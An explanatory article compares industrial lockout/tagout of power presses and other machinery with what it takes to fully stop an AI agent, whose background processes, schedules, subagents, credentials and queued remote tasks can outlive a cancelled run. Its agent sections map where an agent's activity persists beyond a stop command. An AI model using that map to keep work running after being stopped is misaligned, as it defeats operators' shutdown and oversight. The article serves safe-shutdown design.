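# What switching a machine fully off requires, from lockout procedures to AI agents

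## What "off" means for a machine and for an AI agent

A machine is fully off when it can neither act nor start again until someone deliberately releases it. Pressing a stop button does not ensure this by itself. A power press shapes metal by driving a heavy ram down onto a die. If an operator presses stop while the ram is at the top of its stroke, the motor no longer drives the ram, but the ram can still fall under its own weight. OSHA's *Slide-locks* (2007), an instruction to inspectors from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, therefore describes a safety block, a separate prop that keeps the ram from falling "of its own deadweight". Similarly, a programmer can have Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run tests as a background job and then close the window. The tests continue because a separate supervisor program runs the job independently of the window.

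Industry handles the first problem with lockout. Workers cut off every energy source, lock it in the off position, release any remaining energy and test the machine before they touch it. The second problem is newer. An AI agent is a language model plus software that runs it in a loop and lets it use tools and act over many steps. It can launch programs, pass work to other agents and schedule work for later. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) warns that stopping the agent does not necessarily stop what it has set going.

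### Four senses of "off"

People use the word "off" for at least four conditions, and much of the danger comes from taking one for another.

An idle machine or agent is doing nothing at the moment, but the next event can start it. The European Union's Machinery Regulation allows a machine in automatic mode to restart after a stoppage without anyone's intervention, provided that this creates no hazard. Agents spend much of their time in a comparable state. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) separates "awaiting events" from "suspended" and "terminated" in an agent's lifecycle, because an agent may be inactive until an outside trigger arrives and then suddenly become very active. If a user leaves while a repeating task in Claude Code is waiting for its next round, the round still starts on schedule. Someone who sees no activity from a machine or an agent can therefore conclude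 very little from that.

"Off" can also mean that someone has commanded the machine or agent to stop. A stop command works only if the controls that carry it work. Under the US lockout rule, OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, an energy-isolating device, such as a disconnect switch or a line valve, physically prevents energy from reaching the machine. Push buttons and selector switches are part of the control circuit and do not qualify. The EU regulation permits an "operational stop" that leaves the energy supply to the moving parts connected, but the machine must then monitor and maintain the stopped condition, so the safety of the stop depends on that monitoring. For an agent, the usual stop command is a cancellation. Zhu and Wang (2026) note in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that a reply to a cancellation shows only that the service holding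 the task has accepted or attempted a change in the task's status. The underlying work may still go ahead.

In a stronger sense, something is "off" when it is cut off from whatever drives it. For a press, this takes more than opening the disconnect switch, because OSHA defines "energized" as connected to an energy source *or* containing residual or stored energy. A disconnected press is therefore still energized if its ram is raised and unsupported. Propping the ram with safety blocks isn't enough either if the motor stays connected, because the blocks usually hold the ram's dead weight but cannot withstand a powered stroke.

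An agent depends on computing power, access to a model and permissions to use other systems. Shutting down a laptop stops the Claude Code sessions running on it, but not scheduled tasks on Anthropic's servers, which the company advertises as working even when the user's computer is off. Zhu and Wang construct a case closer to the raised ram, in which an agent places a message in a queue at another provider. A controller then cancels the agent's task, gets a reply reporting success, withdraws the credential that started the task, and sees the local program exit. A remote worker process can still pick up the message and act on it.

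In the last sense of "off", the thing cannot restart without a deliberate release. A padlock on a disconnect switch achieves this for a press. The EU regulation requires lockable isolators wherever reconnection could endanger people, and says that resetting an emergency stop may only permit a restart, never cause one. Much software restarts automatically because its makers want it to recover from interruptions. Background sessions in Claude Code resume when a sleeping computer wakes, and if a user opens one that has stopped responding, the supervisor restarts it and the session continues its interrupted reply. Lu describes a program that begins a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent, so stopping the agent triggers new work.

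Meeting one of these conditions does not guarantee meeting the others. A press can have a lock on its disconnect switch while its raised ram has nothing under it to keep it from falling. An agent can have lost all its permissions while a timer still starts it each morning, though these runs have no effect until somebody restores its access.

### A verified full stop

Safety requires all of these conditions, plus proof that they have been met. After a verified full stop, nothing can act or restart without a deliberate release, and the evidence of the stop comes from a source other than the machine or agent that was stopped.

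"Nothing can act" covers a press's ram as well as its motor, and a test run as well as the agent that launched it. A full stop need not be permanent, because it can be deliberately released, as when a locked-out press is put back into service after a repair. Lockout already requires outside evidence. OSHA requires the employee about to do the work to verify that the machine is isolated and de-energized, and to keep verifying for as long as stored energy could build up again to a hazardous level.

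Lu gives the corresponding job for AI agents to an independent verifier, which looks for running programs and pending tasks and confirms that the agents have lost their access. Neither the agents nor the software that shut them down can alter the verifier's criteria or records. By this standard, an agent's own message that it has finished is not evidence, and a "stopped" label is weak evidence when it comes from the software that issued the stop. Lu concedes that a successful check confirms only the conditions that the verifier tested.

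A verified full stop does not reverse what has already happened, and it does not require everything nearby to stop. Lu notes that shutting an agent down cannot necessarily undo a change it has already made to another organisation's system. Zhu and Wang consider a remote worker that serves two customers under separate permissions. Ending the first customer's work properly means closing every route by which that customer's permissions could still produce an effect, while the worker continues to serve the second.

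### The parts of an agent

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a failing test. The agent's model consists of *weights*, which are numbers set during training and stored in files on a server. *Inference* is the computation that applies those weights to text and produces a reply. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) begins by stating that a language model on its own only writes text. The *runtime*, which Joshi calls the harness, turns that text into action. It sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions requested in the reply, sends back the results, and repeats this until the job is done.

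A *tool call* is the part of a reply that requests an action, such as "open this file" or "run the tests". The runtime checks whether the agent is allowed to take that action and, if so, runs the tool. Often the tool runs as a *process*, a running program that the operating system tracks separately from the program that launched it. The agent may also start a *subagent*, a second agent that does part of the work in its own loop. It may set up a *schedule*, a stored instruction to start work at a set time or at regular intervals. To reach other systems, it uses a *credential*, such as a key or an access token, which those systems accept as proof that it is allowed to act.

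An *external effect* is a change the agent makes outside its own runtime, such as a sent message, a payment or an altered server. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) dates such a change by the action's commit point, after which the tool that performs the action can no longer withdraw it by itself. For an email, the commit point is when it is handed over for delivery. Writing the email and submitting it for approval both come before that point.

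Because of this design, an agent runs in separate steps rather than continuously like a motor. Inference ends with each reply, and the runtime keeps the agent going by sending the next request. Cutting off access to the model therefore prevents new tool calls, but a test program that is already running continues because it doesn't need the model.

| Part | What happens to it when the run ends |
|---|---|
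| Model weights | They remain on the server, where other agents may be using them |
| Inference | It ends with each reply |
| Runtime | It ends with its own process, though a supervisor may start it again |
| Tool call | It ends with a result or an error; a program that it launched may continue |
| Process | It lasts until it exits or something kills it, and can outlive the runtime |
| Subagent | It may continue, especially on another computer |
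| Schedule | It persists, unless the runtime ties it to one session |
| Credential | It persists until it expires or its issuer withdraws it |
| External effect | It persists unless someone can reverse it |

Inference is thus the only part that reliably exists just while the agent is working. The runtime is meant to end with the run, and tool calls, processes and subagents usually do, but a process can keep running after the program that started it has ended, in which case it is called an orphan process.

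Saved records also persist. Joshi's runtime keeps a transcript of each conversation, from which it can rebuild everything else after a crash. Sharma and Shah distinguish durable memory, which carries over between tasks, from the short-lived context that a runtime assembles for a stretch of reasoning. They also observe that an agent can keep its identity when its process restarts or moves to another machine, so killing a process does not establish that the agent is gone.

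### Pausing, cancelling, terminating and decommissioning

Pausing an agent suspends its run and saves its state so that it can continue later, typically while a person decides whether to approve an action. According to Khan, an operator who pauses an agent expects that no action needing approval will take place before the decision, that a rejected action will never take place, and that resuming will not repeat an action already done. An operator who cancels a run also expects nothing more to happen once they have seen it stop. Khan tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents, and none fully met these expectations. Five of the six offer approval before an action, and in all five, pausing one branch of the work did not stop an action in a parallel branch.

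Pausing differs from cancelling in that the operator intends the run to continue later. Cancelling only requests that a task end, and the task or its host may carry out the request late, partly or not at all. Zhu and Wang regard some of this unreliability as unavoidable, because an irreversible step in the remote work may already have happened when the request arrives.

Terminating goes further and ends the agent's run whether or not the agent cooperates. An operator can kill the runtime's process instantly, but Sharma and Shah call termination "nontrivial" for agents, which may leave behind unfinished tool calls and permissions they have passed on. They propose fixed rules for cleaning up: cancel the outstanding calls, withdraw the access tokens, close the sessions and write a final record. If a call cannot be cancelled, the system should record a plan for handling its consequences. Even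 after this cleanup, a schedule or a person may start the agent again from its saved state.

Decommissioning retires an agent permanently. The operator removes the schedules, credentials, memory and configuration that would let it return, and keeps any records an investigator might need. Most "delete" buttons do less. For example, deleting a session from the list in Claude Code leaves the transcript on the user's machine, and the user can restore the session from it.

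Deleting a model's weights is different from stopping their use. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a case in which public use stopped but the models were not deleted. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It then restored access in stages, and Fable 5 was back in worldwide service on 1 July. Deletion would have been far more drastic, and it could also have been less effective at stopping a particular runaway task. Destroying every copy of a model's weights prevents further inference with them, but it does not stop programs that an agent has launched, cancel messages it has queued or revoke credentials it has given to others. A runtime with a saved transcript could even continue the work with a different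 model.

### What might carry over from industry

It is unclear which parts of industrial lockout practice carry over to software. Lockout developed around machines whose energy sources a worker can find, count and lock. An AI agent can create new schedules, subagents and credentials while it works, some of them on other people's computers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a difficulty already present in the public debate over kill switches, which is that a system spread over many machines has no single plug to pull. Software has no obvious equivalent of the padlock, and it is not obvious who should hold the key. Nor is it clear what corresponds to the energy in a raised ram, whether anyone can release it safely, or what test would show an operator that nothing can still run.

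## How lockout works, step by step

The main US law on lockout is 29 CFR 1910.147, a rule that OSHA published on 1 September 1989. It applies when people service or maintain a machine that could injure them by starting unexpectedly or releasing stored energy. Employers must have a procedure for making such machines safe, train their staff in it, and check at least once a year that people follow it.

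Before 1989 the US had lockout rules only for particular equipment, such as cranes, sawmills and bakery machines. OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989), the notice that introduced the new general rule, pointed out that some of the old rules required a machine to be lockable without requiring anyone to lock it. Where no specific rule applied, OSHA usually had to rely on employers' general duty to keep workplaces safe. If an employer contested the case, the agency had to prove that the hazard was recognised and could cause death or serious harm. In 1979 the United Automobile Workers, a trade union, petitioned for an emergency rule and submitted summaries of accidents that had killed 22 of its members since 1974. OSHA refused the emergency rule but began drafting a general one, which it based mainly on a voluntary standard that the American National Standards Institute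 (ANSI) published in 1982.

One accident that OSHA listed in the notice killed a worker who was partly inside an asphalt mixer, changing its paddles. A colleague dusting in the control room knocked a toggle switch, and the mixer's door closed on the worker's head. Nobody had cut the electricity to the switches or the compressed air that moved the door.

The rule covers general industry, but not construction, agriculture, maritime work, oil and gas drilling, or the plant that electric utilities use to generate and distribute power. It also excludes normal production, where machine guards are supposed to protect the operator. In OSHA's example, an operator who adjusts the wood on a table saw with the guards in place is doing production work, but one who removes the guard to free a jammed piece is servicing the saw, so the rule applies. Small, routine adjustments during production are exempt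 if the employer protects people in another way. Work on a machine with an ordinary plug is also exempt if the person doing it has unplugged the machine and keeps sole control of the plug, which then serves as the lock.

### The sequence on a press

A mechanic needs to replace the worn ejector on an imaginary power press. The ejector pushes finished pieces out of the die and runs on compressed air at 6 bar. An electronic drive, fed at 480 volts, controls the motor that moves the ram. The ram and the upper die together weigh two tonnes, and they must be at the top of the stroke for the mechanic to reach the ejector.

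Before anyone turns the press off, OSHA requires the mechanic to know what kinds of energy it contains, how much of each, and how to control them. The amounts matter because a block that can hold up a light ram may collapse under a heavy one. The design matters too. On some presses, air cylinders help hold up the ram, so letting the air out before blocking the ram could bring it down. For this reason, employers generally have to write down the procedure for each machine. They don't need a written procedure for equipment with a single energy source, no stored energy and one lock, among other conditions, but the press meets none of those three.

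The employer or the mechanic then notifies the "affected employees", OSHA's term for the press's operators and anyone else whose job takes them into the area. These employees don't apply locks themselves, but they need to know why the press has stopped and that they must not try to restart it.

The mechanic then shuts the press down with its normal controls. OSHA asks for an orderly stop because a sudden one can create new hazards. On this press, cutting the power halfway through a stroke could leave the ram resting on a half-formed part. Once the ram has stopped at the top, the mechanic opens the electrical disconnect switch and closes the air supply valve. The rule requires workers to find and operate every device needed to isolate the machine, which may mean walking to a valve on the far side of the building.

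The mechanic now fixes a personal lock on the switch and another on the valve, so nobody can move either one back. The mechanic then deals with the energy still inside the press by opening a vent to let the trapped air out, waiting for the capacitors in the drive to discharge, and placing safety blocks under the ram. The locks go on first because the blocks could fail if the press made a powered stroke.

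Gravity can't be switched off, so OSHA's list of energy-isolating devices includes a block alongside switches and valves. In its 1989 notice, OSHA recommended either restraining the part that could move or dissipating the stored energy, for instance by relaxing a spring or lowering a raised part until it can fall no further. If the mechanic's job allowed it, resting the ram at the bottom of its stroke would be simpler than propping it up.

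Waiting for a machine to run down is only safe if someone checks that it has stopped. Two workers were repairing a press brake, a machine that bends sheet metal. The power had been off for ten minutes when they fitted a metal bar into the flywheel casing to turn the flywheel by hand, but the flywheel was still spinning. They lost control of the bar, which flew across the workplace and killed a colleague who was watching from a ladder.

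### Testing before touching

The last step before the repair is verification. The rule does not prescribe a single method, but a common one is the try-to-start test. The mechanic makes sure nobody is near the ram, presses the normal start button and watches for movement. The mechanic then returns the controls to "off", because a switch left at "on" could start the press as soon as someone restores the power.

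The test exists because people sometimes lock the wrong thing. In a US government survey of workers hurt in 1980 while cleaning or repairing equipment, OSHA found two accidents that had happened after a lockout. In one, the lock was on the wrong power line. In the other, someone had spliced a second power line into the wiring beyond the lock. Both locks may have been secure, but pressing the start button would probably have exposed the mistake in the first case, and in the second as well if the extra line was live.

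Each kind of energy needs its own test, and pressing the start button is not enough even for electricity. A blown fuse in the control circuit or an open guard could keep the press from starting with 480 volts still at the drive, so the mechanic should measure the voltage too. If the ejector's push button works an electrically operated air valve, the button will do nothing once the electricity is off, even if the air line is still under pressure. The mechanic has to read the pressure gauge or work the air valve by hand. Pressing buttons also doesn't test whether the blocks can hold the ram.

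| Energy | Isolation point | Energy left behind | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 480 volts | Disconnect switch, locked open | Charge in the drive's capacitors, which the mechanic allows to drain | A voltage tester reads zero at the drive, and the start button has no effect |
| Compressed air, 6 bar | Supply valve, locked closed | Air in the line beyond the valve, which the mechanic vents | The gauge reads zero, and working the ejector's valve by hand moves nothing |
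| Gravity, two tonnes | Safety blocks under the ram | The ram's weight, which the blocks support | The blocks fit closely, stand firm and have the strength for two tonnes |

A machine that passes the check can also become unsafe later. If the locked air valve leaks slightly and the vent closes, pressure will build up in the line while the mechanic's hands are beside the ejector. OSHA therefore requires continued verification, which on the press could mean leaving the vent open and the gauge in view until the job is finished.

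### Releasing the press

Restarting the press also follows a set sequence, because a machine can injure someone as it starts. The mechanic removes tools and checks that the parts are intact and the guards are back in place. The blocks must also come out before the motor regains power. The mechanic then checks that everyone is clear and removes the locks. Affected employees must be told that the locks are off before anyone starts the press.

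Sometimes a worker needs power halfway through a job, for example to see whether the new ejector lines up with the die. OSHA requires workers to clear away the tools, move people out and take off the locks, in that order, before they energise the machine. To resume the repair, they must shut down, isolate and lock the machine again, because the earlier test does not show what state the press is in after it has run.

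### One person, one lock

Each lock protects a particular person, so the person who applied it normally removes it. The lock must show whose it is, and nobody may use it for any other purpose. It must be strong enough that removing it without the key takes bolt cutters or similar force. If its owner has gone home and left it on, the employer may have it removed, but only under a documented procedure. The employer must first verify that the owner is not on the site and make every reasonable effort to reach them. The owner must know the lock is gone before starting work there again.

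Tagout replaces the lock with a warning label. A typical tag is marked "Do Not Operate" and hangs from the switch or valve on something at least as strong as a nylon cable tie, but it cannot stop anyone from moving the handle. The OSHA rule requires workers who use tags to learn that tags "may evoke a false sense of security". Tags are meant for equipment that cannot take a lock. If the equipment can take a lock, the employer must use one or show that tags protect workers equally well, which generally requires an additional safeguard such as removing the valve handle. Machines installed since January 1990 must have isolating devices that accept locks.

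Individual locks become unwieldy on large jobs. If forty people were working on a production line with twenty isolation points, giving everyone a lock on every point would take 800 locks. A group lockbox reduces that to sixty. A supervisor or another authorised worker puts one lock on each of the twenty points and places the keys in a box, and all forty workers then put their own locks on the box. Nobody can get at the keys until every worker has finished and removed their lock.

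In a group lockout, one authorised employee is responsible for a set number of workers and must be able to tell at any time who is exposed to the machine. If several crews are involved, another authorised employee coordinates them. OSHA's *The Control of Hazardous Energy* (2008), a manual for the agency's inspectors, includes a verification system as part of organising a group lockout. According to the title of one letter among OSHA's *Letters of Interpretation*, authorised employees in a group lockout "must have the opportunity to verify energy isolation", so they don't have to take a supervisor's word for it.

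Protection also has to continue through a change of shift. The rule requires an orderly transfer between departing and arriving workers but leaves the details to employers. The simplest way is for the arriving mechanic to put a lock on before the departing one takes theirs off. In the reverse order, anyone could start the press between the two steps.

### Why a stop button does not isolate a machine

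A push button usually sends a signal to a relay or a computer, which is supposed to switch off the motor's current. But the relay's contacts can weld together, a short circuit can create a false start signal, or another person can press the wrong button. The mechanic beside the ram cannot see any of this. Opening a disconnect switch puts a physical gap in the supply, and a lock keeps the gap open. OSHA therefore does not accept push buttons or other control-circuit devices as isolation.

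Emergency stops don't isolate a machine either. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the moving parts, which then coast or brake to a halt. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest under control, then cuts it. A category 2 stop brings the machine to rest in the same way but leaves the power on.

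An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the international standard on emergency stops. It must keep the machine stopped until someone resets it by hand. This works well for halting a press that has caught an operator's sleeve, but it protects a mechanic inside the die space poorly, because anyone can reset the button without knowing that the mechanic is there. The air line also remains full, and nothing props up the ram. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a supplier's guide, describes emergency stops as a backup for emergencies only.

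Some machines also have an "emergency off". Unlike an emergency stop, it switches off the machine's electrical supply to protect people from electric shock, according to *stop and emergency stop function* by Kollmorgen, a maker of motors and drives. This comes closer to isolation, but on the press it would not remove the hazards from the compressed air or the weight of the ram, and the control alone would not secure the supply in the off position.

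Modern drives have a more sophisticated function called *safe torque off*, which prevents the drive from giving the motor the power to turn. Manufacturers build it to demanding reliability standards. The drive itself stays live, although the function's name can suggest that the equipment is safe to work on. Schneider Electric's *Requirements for Using the Safety Function* warns that the mains voltage and the voltage on the drive's internal DC circuit both remain, and that a separate switch must disconnect the drive from the mains. Schneider Electric adds that a vertical load may need further measures, such as a service brake, because the function cuts the motor's power at once while a holding brake takes time to engage. On the press, the ram could drop during that delay.

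Safe torque off may not prevent a restart, either. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safe Torque Off function* warns that, depending on its settings, a drive may restart automatically once its safety inputs receive a valid signal again. Until then, the motor could be still while the drive's circuits are live and no lock is in place.

### The case for accepting better control circuits

Some employers argue that OSHA's exclusion of control circuits is out of date. Control circuits in 1989 were often a single relay and a button. Newer circuits can have duplicate components that check one another, and can go to a safe state when a component fails. In 2019 OSHA asked the public for evidence on when such circuits could replace energy-isolating devices, and acknowledged that they might be just as safe in at least some circumstances.

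The argument is strongest where conventional lockout interferes with the job. The committee responsible for the ANSI standard observed that some tasks need energy, that some equipment needs energy to stay in a safe state, and that repeatedly operating an isolating device can itself increase the risk. A mechanic setting up the press might have to move the ram dozens of times in small steps, and requiring a full lockout between steps would tempt people to skip it. In 2016 the committee revised its standard to permit alternative methods, but only after a risk assessment, and kept lockout as the primary method.

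OSHA had already tried this on a small scale in 2016, when it allowed Nucor Steel Connecticut to use a "trapped key" system while workers ground the rolls of a steel mill. Safety relays held the machine off, and it could not restart without a single key, which workers secured in a group lockbox. The agency concluded that the exposed workers kept personal control over restarting, that they could verify the machine was de-energised, and that everyone at risk could be identified before a restart. Workers tested the system by trying to start the machine. Faults such as welded relay contacts would not cause a dangerous failure without alerting them.

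Nucor's exemption shows that OSHA was willing to accept a control circuit that, like a lock, gave the person at risk control over the machine and a test they could carry out. This is a useful precedent for software, where a worker often has no physical switch to lock. But the exemption covered only one task at one company, and OSHA judged the complete system rather than the relays alone, so it does not show that a well-made button is as good as a disconnect switch. OSHA has since revoked the exemption, though in 2021 it granted another company, Gestamp West Virginia, a permanent exemption from parts of the lockout rule.

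International standards allow more use of control systems than the US rule does. Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) grade a safety circuit by how reliably it performs its function, considering its components, its surroundings and the consequences of a failure. A manual for ABB drives, *The Safe torque off function*, lists the function as meeting EN 1037, a European standard on preventing unexpected start-up. Under the US rule, the same function would not count as an energy-isolating device. But preventing a motor from starting is only part of lockout, so the difference is smaller than it may seem. Even in Europe, a mechanic who relied on safe torque off alone would still have to deal with a live drive, a pressurized air line and an unsupported ram.

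The US may move closer to the international approach. Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026) reported in July that OSHA planned to publish a proposed rule by November 2026, which would probably cover computer-based controls. The agenda entry, reproduced in SAFTENG's *OSHA Plans to submit another NPRM for LOTO in November*, classes the change as deregulatory and lists the analysis of risks, costs and benefits as still "under development". A proposal would not by itself change what employers may do, because OSHA must first consider public comments and adopt a final rule. For now, the 1989 definition applies to the press, and the mechanic still has to open the disconnect switch and lock it.

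## Energy that remains after the power is cut

Once the mechanic has locked the press's disconnect switch and air valve, no more energy should enter the machine, but the energy already inside can still kill. How to make it safe depends on whether it will dissipate by itself. Electric charge can drain away in minutes and a flywheel coasts to rest, so the mechanic can wait and then check. A raised ram or a compressed spring may stay dangerous for years, so the mechanic has to release or restrain it. The fuel in a shut-down nuclear reactor keeps producing heat that nobody can switch off, so it needs cooling for as long as the heat lasts.

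### Energy that drains away by itself

A capacitor stores electric charge. The press's drive converts its 480-volt supply to direct current at nearly 700 volts and uses capacitors to smooth it. The energy in a capacitor, in joules, is

E = CV²/2

where C is the capacitance in farads and V is the voltage. Capacitors totalling 2,000 microfarads (0.002 farads) at 700 volts therefore hold 0.002 × 700² / 2 = 490 joules. The two-tonne ram would release about as much by falling 2.5 centimetres, but a capacitor can deliver most of its energy in a fraction of a second to anyone who touches its terminals.

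Drives usually have a resistor connected across the capacitors to drain them. After t seconds, the voltage is

V(t) = V0 · exp(−t/RC)

where V0 is the starting voltage and R is the resistance in ohms. With a 50,000-ohm resistor, RC is 100 seconds. Falling from 700 volts to 60, a common safety limit for direct current, takes 100 × ln(700/60) = 246 seconds, or just over four minutes. A mechanic who opened the cabinet after one minute would find 384 volts.

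The calculation assumes that the resistor works. If it has burnt out, the capacitors can stay charged for much longer with no outward sign, so the mechanic waits the full time, tests the meter on a source known to be live, and then measures the voltage. OSHAcademy, a training provider, lists grounding as a way to discharge capacitors. Doing this with a bare wire could cause a violent arc. A discharge tool with a 100-ohm resistor limits the current to 7 amperes and still lowers the voltage to 60 volts in half a second.

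For a flywheel, the energy is

E = Iω²/2

where ω is the speed in radians per second and I is the moment of inertia, which depends on the wheel's mass and how far that mass lies from the axle. A solid disc weighing 500 kilograms, with a radius of half a metre, has a moment of inertia of 62.5 kg·m². At 300 revolutions per minute, ω is 31.4 and the disc holds about 31,000 joules, more than sixty times as much as the capacitors.

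If friction in the bearings exerts a steady torque of 2 newton-metres, the disc takes 62.5 × 31.4 / 2 ≈ 980 seconds, or about 16 minutes, to stop. After ten minutes, the time that had passed in the press brake accident, it would still be turning at nearly 120 revolutions per minute, with about 4,700 joules left. A brake would stop it sooner. Someone still has to confirm that the disc has stopped by looking at it or reading a working speed sensor, which may be difficult if a guard hides the disc and the sensor lost power with the machine.

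Heat also drains away, but often more slowly. A part that cools by ΔT loses energy E = mcΔT, where m is its mass and c is its specific heat. A 500-kilogram steel plate from a moulding press, cooling from 180°C to 50°C, gives off 500 × 490 × 130 ≈ 32 million joules. Cooling roughly follows the same exponential curve as the capacitor's voltage. In a room at 20°C, a plate with a time constant of three hours would need about five hours to reach 50°C. The mechanic should measure the plate's temperature directly, because the press's own display may have gone off with the power.

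### Energy that someone must release

The energy of a raised load is E = mgh, where m is its mass, g is 9.81 m/s² and h is the height it can fall. At the top of its 30-centimetre stroke, the two-tonne ram holds 2,000 × 9.81 × 0.3 ≈ 5,900 joules. If it fell freely, it would reach the bottom in about a quarter of a second, too fast for anyone to pull a hand away.

This is also why safety blocks must fit closely. If the ram dropped one centimetre onto a block that compressed by one millimetre, the block would absorb the energy of an 11-millimetre fall within that one millimetre. The average force would be eleven times the ram's weight, or about 216,000 newtons, which might break a block that could easily hold the ram at rest.

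A spring stores energy E = kx²/2, where k is its stiffness and x is how far it has moved from its relaxed length. A spring with a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, compressed by ten centimetres, holds 250 joules and pushes with 5,000 newtons. A mechanic can release it gradually with a tool or pin it in place, and can check that it is slack by comparing its length with its relaxed length. But some springs serve a purpose while a machine is off. In many hoists, a spring holds the brake on, so relaxing it would drop the load. Some large circuit breakers keep a wound spring ready to close their contacts, and releasing that spring at the wrong moment could reconnect the supply.

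Compressed gas can hold far more energy than a spring. If gas expands slowly at a constant temperature, the work it can do on its surroundings is

E = pV · ln(p/p0) − (p − p0)V

where p is its absolute pressure, V is its volume and p0 is atmospheric pressure. The second term is the work spent pushing back the surrounding air. A 100-litre tank of air at 6 bar above atmospheric pressure, or 7 bar absolute, can deliver about 76,000 joules. In a sudden release the gas cools and does less work, but still tens of thousands of joules. The same tank full of water at the same pressure would store only about 8 joules, because water hardly compresses.

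Hydraulic oil hardly compresses, so hydraulic machines that need a reserve of energy store it in an accumulator, a steel vessel in which oil squeezes a bag of nitrogen. If 5 litres of nitrogen at 200 bar expand to 10 litres, they deliver about 20,000,000 × 0.005 × ln 2 ≈ 69,000 joules. That energy can still move the machine after the pump stops, so the mechanic opens a valve that returns the oil to its reservoir, checks that the gauge falls to zero, and works the controls to confirm that nothing moves. The bag still contains nitrogen at about 100 bar, which the mechanic must release separately before anyone dismantles the vessel.

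A pressure gauge can read zero while some pressure remains. UKOPA's *The safe isolation of plant and equipment* (2004), a consultation draft of British guidance for the oil, gas and chemical industries, advises that gauges reliably show the presence of pressure but not its complete absence. Gauges built for high pressures often respond poorly to low ones. A gauge with a range of 250 bar and an error of 1% of that range could read zero at 2 bar. On a hatch 30 centimetres across, 2 bar exerts a force of about 14,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a car. The draft recommends a final check at an open vent.

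A vent blocked by dirt can also make a pipe seem empty when it is still under pressure. Hydrates, ice-like solids that form from water and hydrocarbons under pressure, can plug a pipe. A test beyond the plug finds no pressure, but the gas trapped behind it escapes when the hydrates melt. Non-return valves let fluid through in only one direction, so opening a vent on one side may leave the other side full.

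Steam stores energy as both pressure and heat. OSHA (2007), answering questions about an underground network carrying steam at 135 pounds per square inch (about 9 bar), warned that steam can escape suddenly at valves and flanges. At that pressure, water can remain liquid at about 180°C. If someone opens a pipe containing this water, roughly 15% of it boils almost at once. Workers therefore need to vent the steam, drain the water from the low points, and check both the temperature and the pressure.

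Reactive chemicals are harder to check, because a mixture can be cold and at atmospheric pressure and still burn or explode later. Workers drain the equipment, flush it with water or detergent, and purge it with nitrogen. Liquid can still remain in a low stretch of pipe, so they have to find and drain every low point. A gas detector then shows whether flammable vapour remains. For the strictest jobs, UKOPA lists a reading below 1% of the lower explosive limit immediately before work starts. That limit is the lowest concentration of vapour in air that can burn. Large vessels may need samples from the top, middle and bottom, because some gases sink and others rise.

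Opening equipment can start a fire. Processing hydrocarbons that contain hydrogen sulphide can leave a type of iron scale that ignites when it meets oxygen. Venting the pressure does not prevent this, so workers keep the scale wet or under an inert gas until they have removed it.

### Heat that nobody can switch off

A nuclear reactor makes heat by splitting atoms in a chain reaction. Inserting the control rods stops the chain reaction, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep producing heat as they decay. Touran (2011), a nuclear engineer, puts this *decay heat* at 6–7% of full power immediately after shutdown.

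The fragments include isotopes with half-lives from under a second to many years. The short-lived ones disappear first and leave the slower ones, so decay heat has no single time constant like a capacitor's. The Way-Wigner approximation describes the overall decline:

P/P0 = 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

P is the decay heat, P0 is the reactor's power before shutdown, t is the time in seconds since shutdown, and T is the time in seconds the reactor had been running. The constant of 0.066 comes from a technical note by Hokkaido University (2025), which applies the formula from one second after shutdown onwards. In the note, the formula agrees well with a simulation that tracks 1,300 fission products and 21 heavier isotopes.

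The formula's attribution is uncertain. Hokkaido University calls it the Borst-Wheeler formula. A version is credited to Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner, but according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat*, that version does not seem to appear in either of the papers cited for it.

A reactor that had produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year, or about 31.5 million seconds, would still produce 32 megawatts an hour after shutdown, when t is 3,600 and the fraction is 0.066 × (0.194 − 0.032) = 0.0107. After a day, the fraction would be 0.066 × (0.103 − 0.032) = 0.0047, or 14 megawatts. The table also shows how much water this heat could boil away if the water were already at its boiling point at atmospheric pressure.

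| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat | Water boiled away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.07% | 32 MW | 14 kg per second |
| 1 day | 0.47% | 14 MW | 6 kg per second |
| 1 week | 0.25% | 8 MW | 3 kg per second |

These figures are approximate. Argonne National Laboratory expects formulas of this type to overestimate the heat by a factor of two at most, and considers them useful for only a few days after shutdown. For the first hour, however, other common estimates are higher, at around 1.5% of full power. More exact methods add up many decay curves. Argonne's *Decay Heat* describes a US standard that uses 23 exponential terms for each of four fissionable isotopes.

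On any of these estimates, the reactor still needs cooling after shutdown. Without it, the fuel heats up until it melts, as Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* explains, and the decay heat remains significant for weeks or months. Fuel removed from the reactor also needs cooling. Some newer designs circulate the coolant without pumps, but they still need a place to release the heat.

Cutting every energy source, which makes a press safer, could therefore destroy a reactor by stopping its cooling pumps. No single test would allow the operators to walk away, so they have to keep watching the temperature, water level and coolant flow. Some stored chemicals need similar attention. Certain organic peroxides decompose and give off heat if they get too warm, so a plant that shuts down for repairs has to keep them refrigerated or move them elsewhere.

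### Energy that builds up again

Verification continues because even a slight leak past the press's locked air valve can build up a large force. If the valve leaks a tenth of a litre of air per minute, measured at atmospheric pressure, into a closed two-litre line, the pressure in the line rises by 0.05 bar a minute and reaches 2 bar after forty minutes. On an ejector piston ten centimetres across, that pressure exerts a force of about 1,570 newtons, equal to the weight of 160 kilograms.

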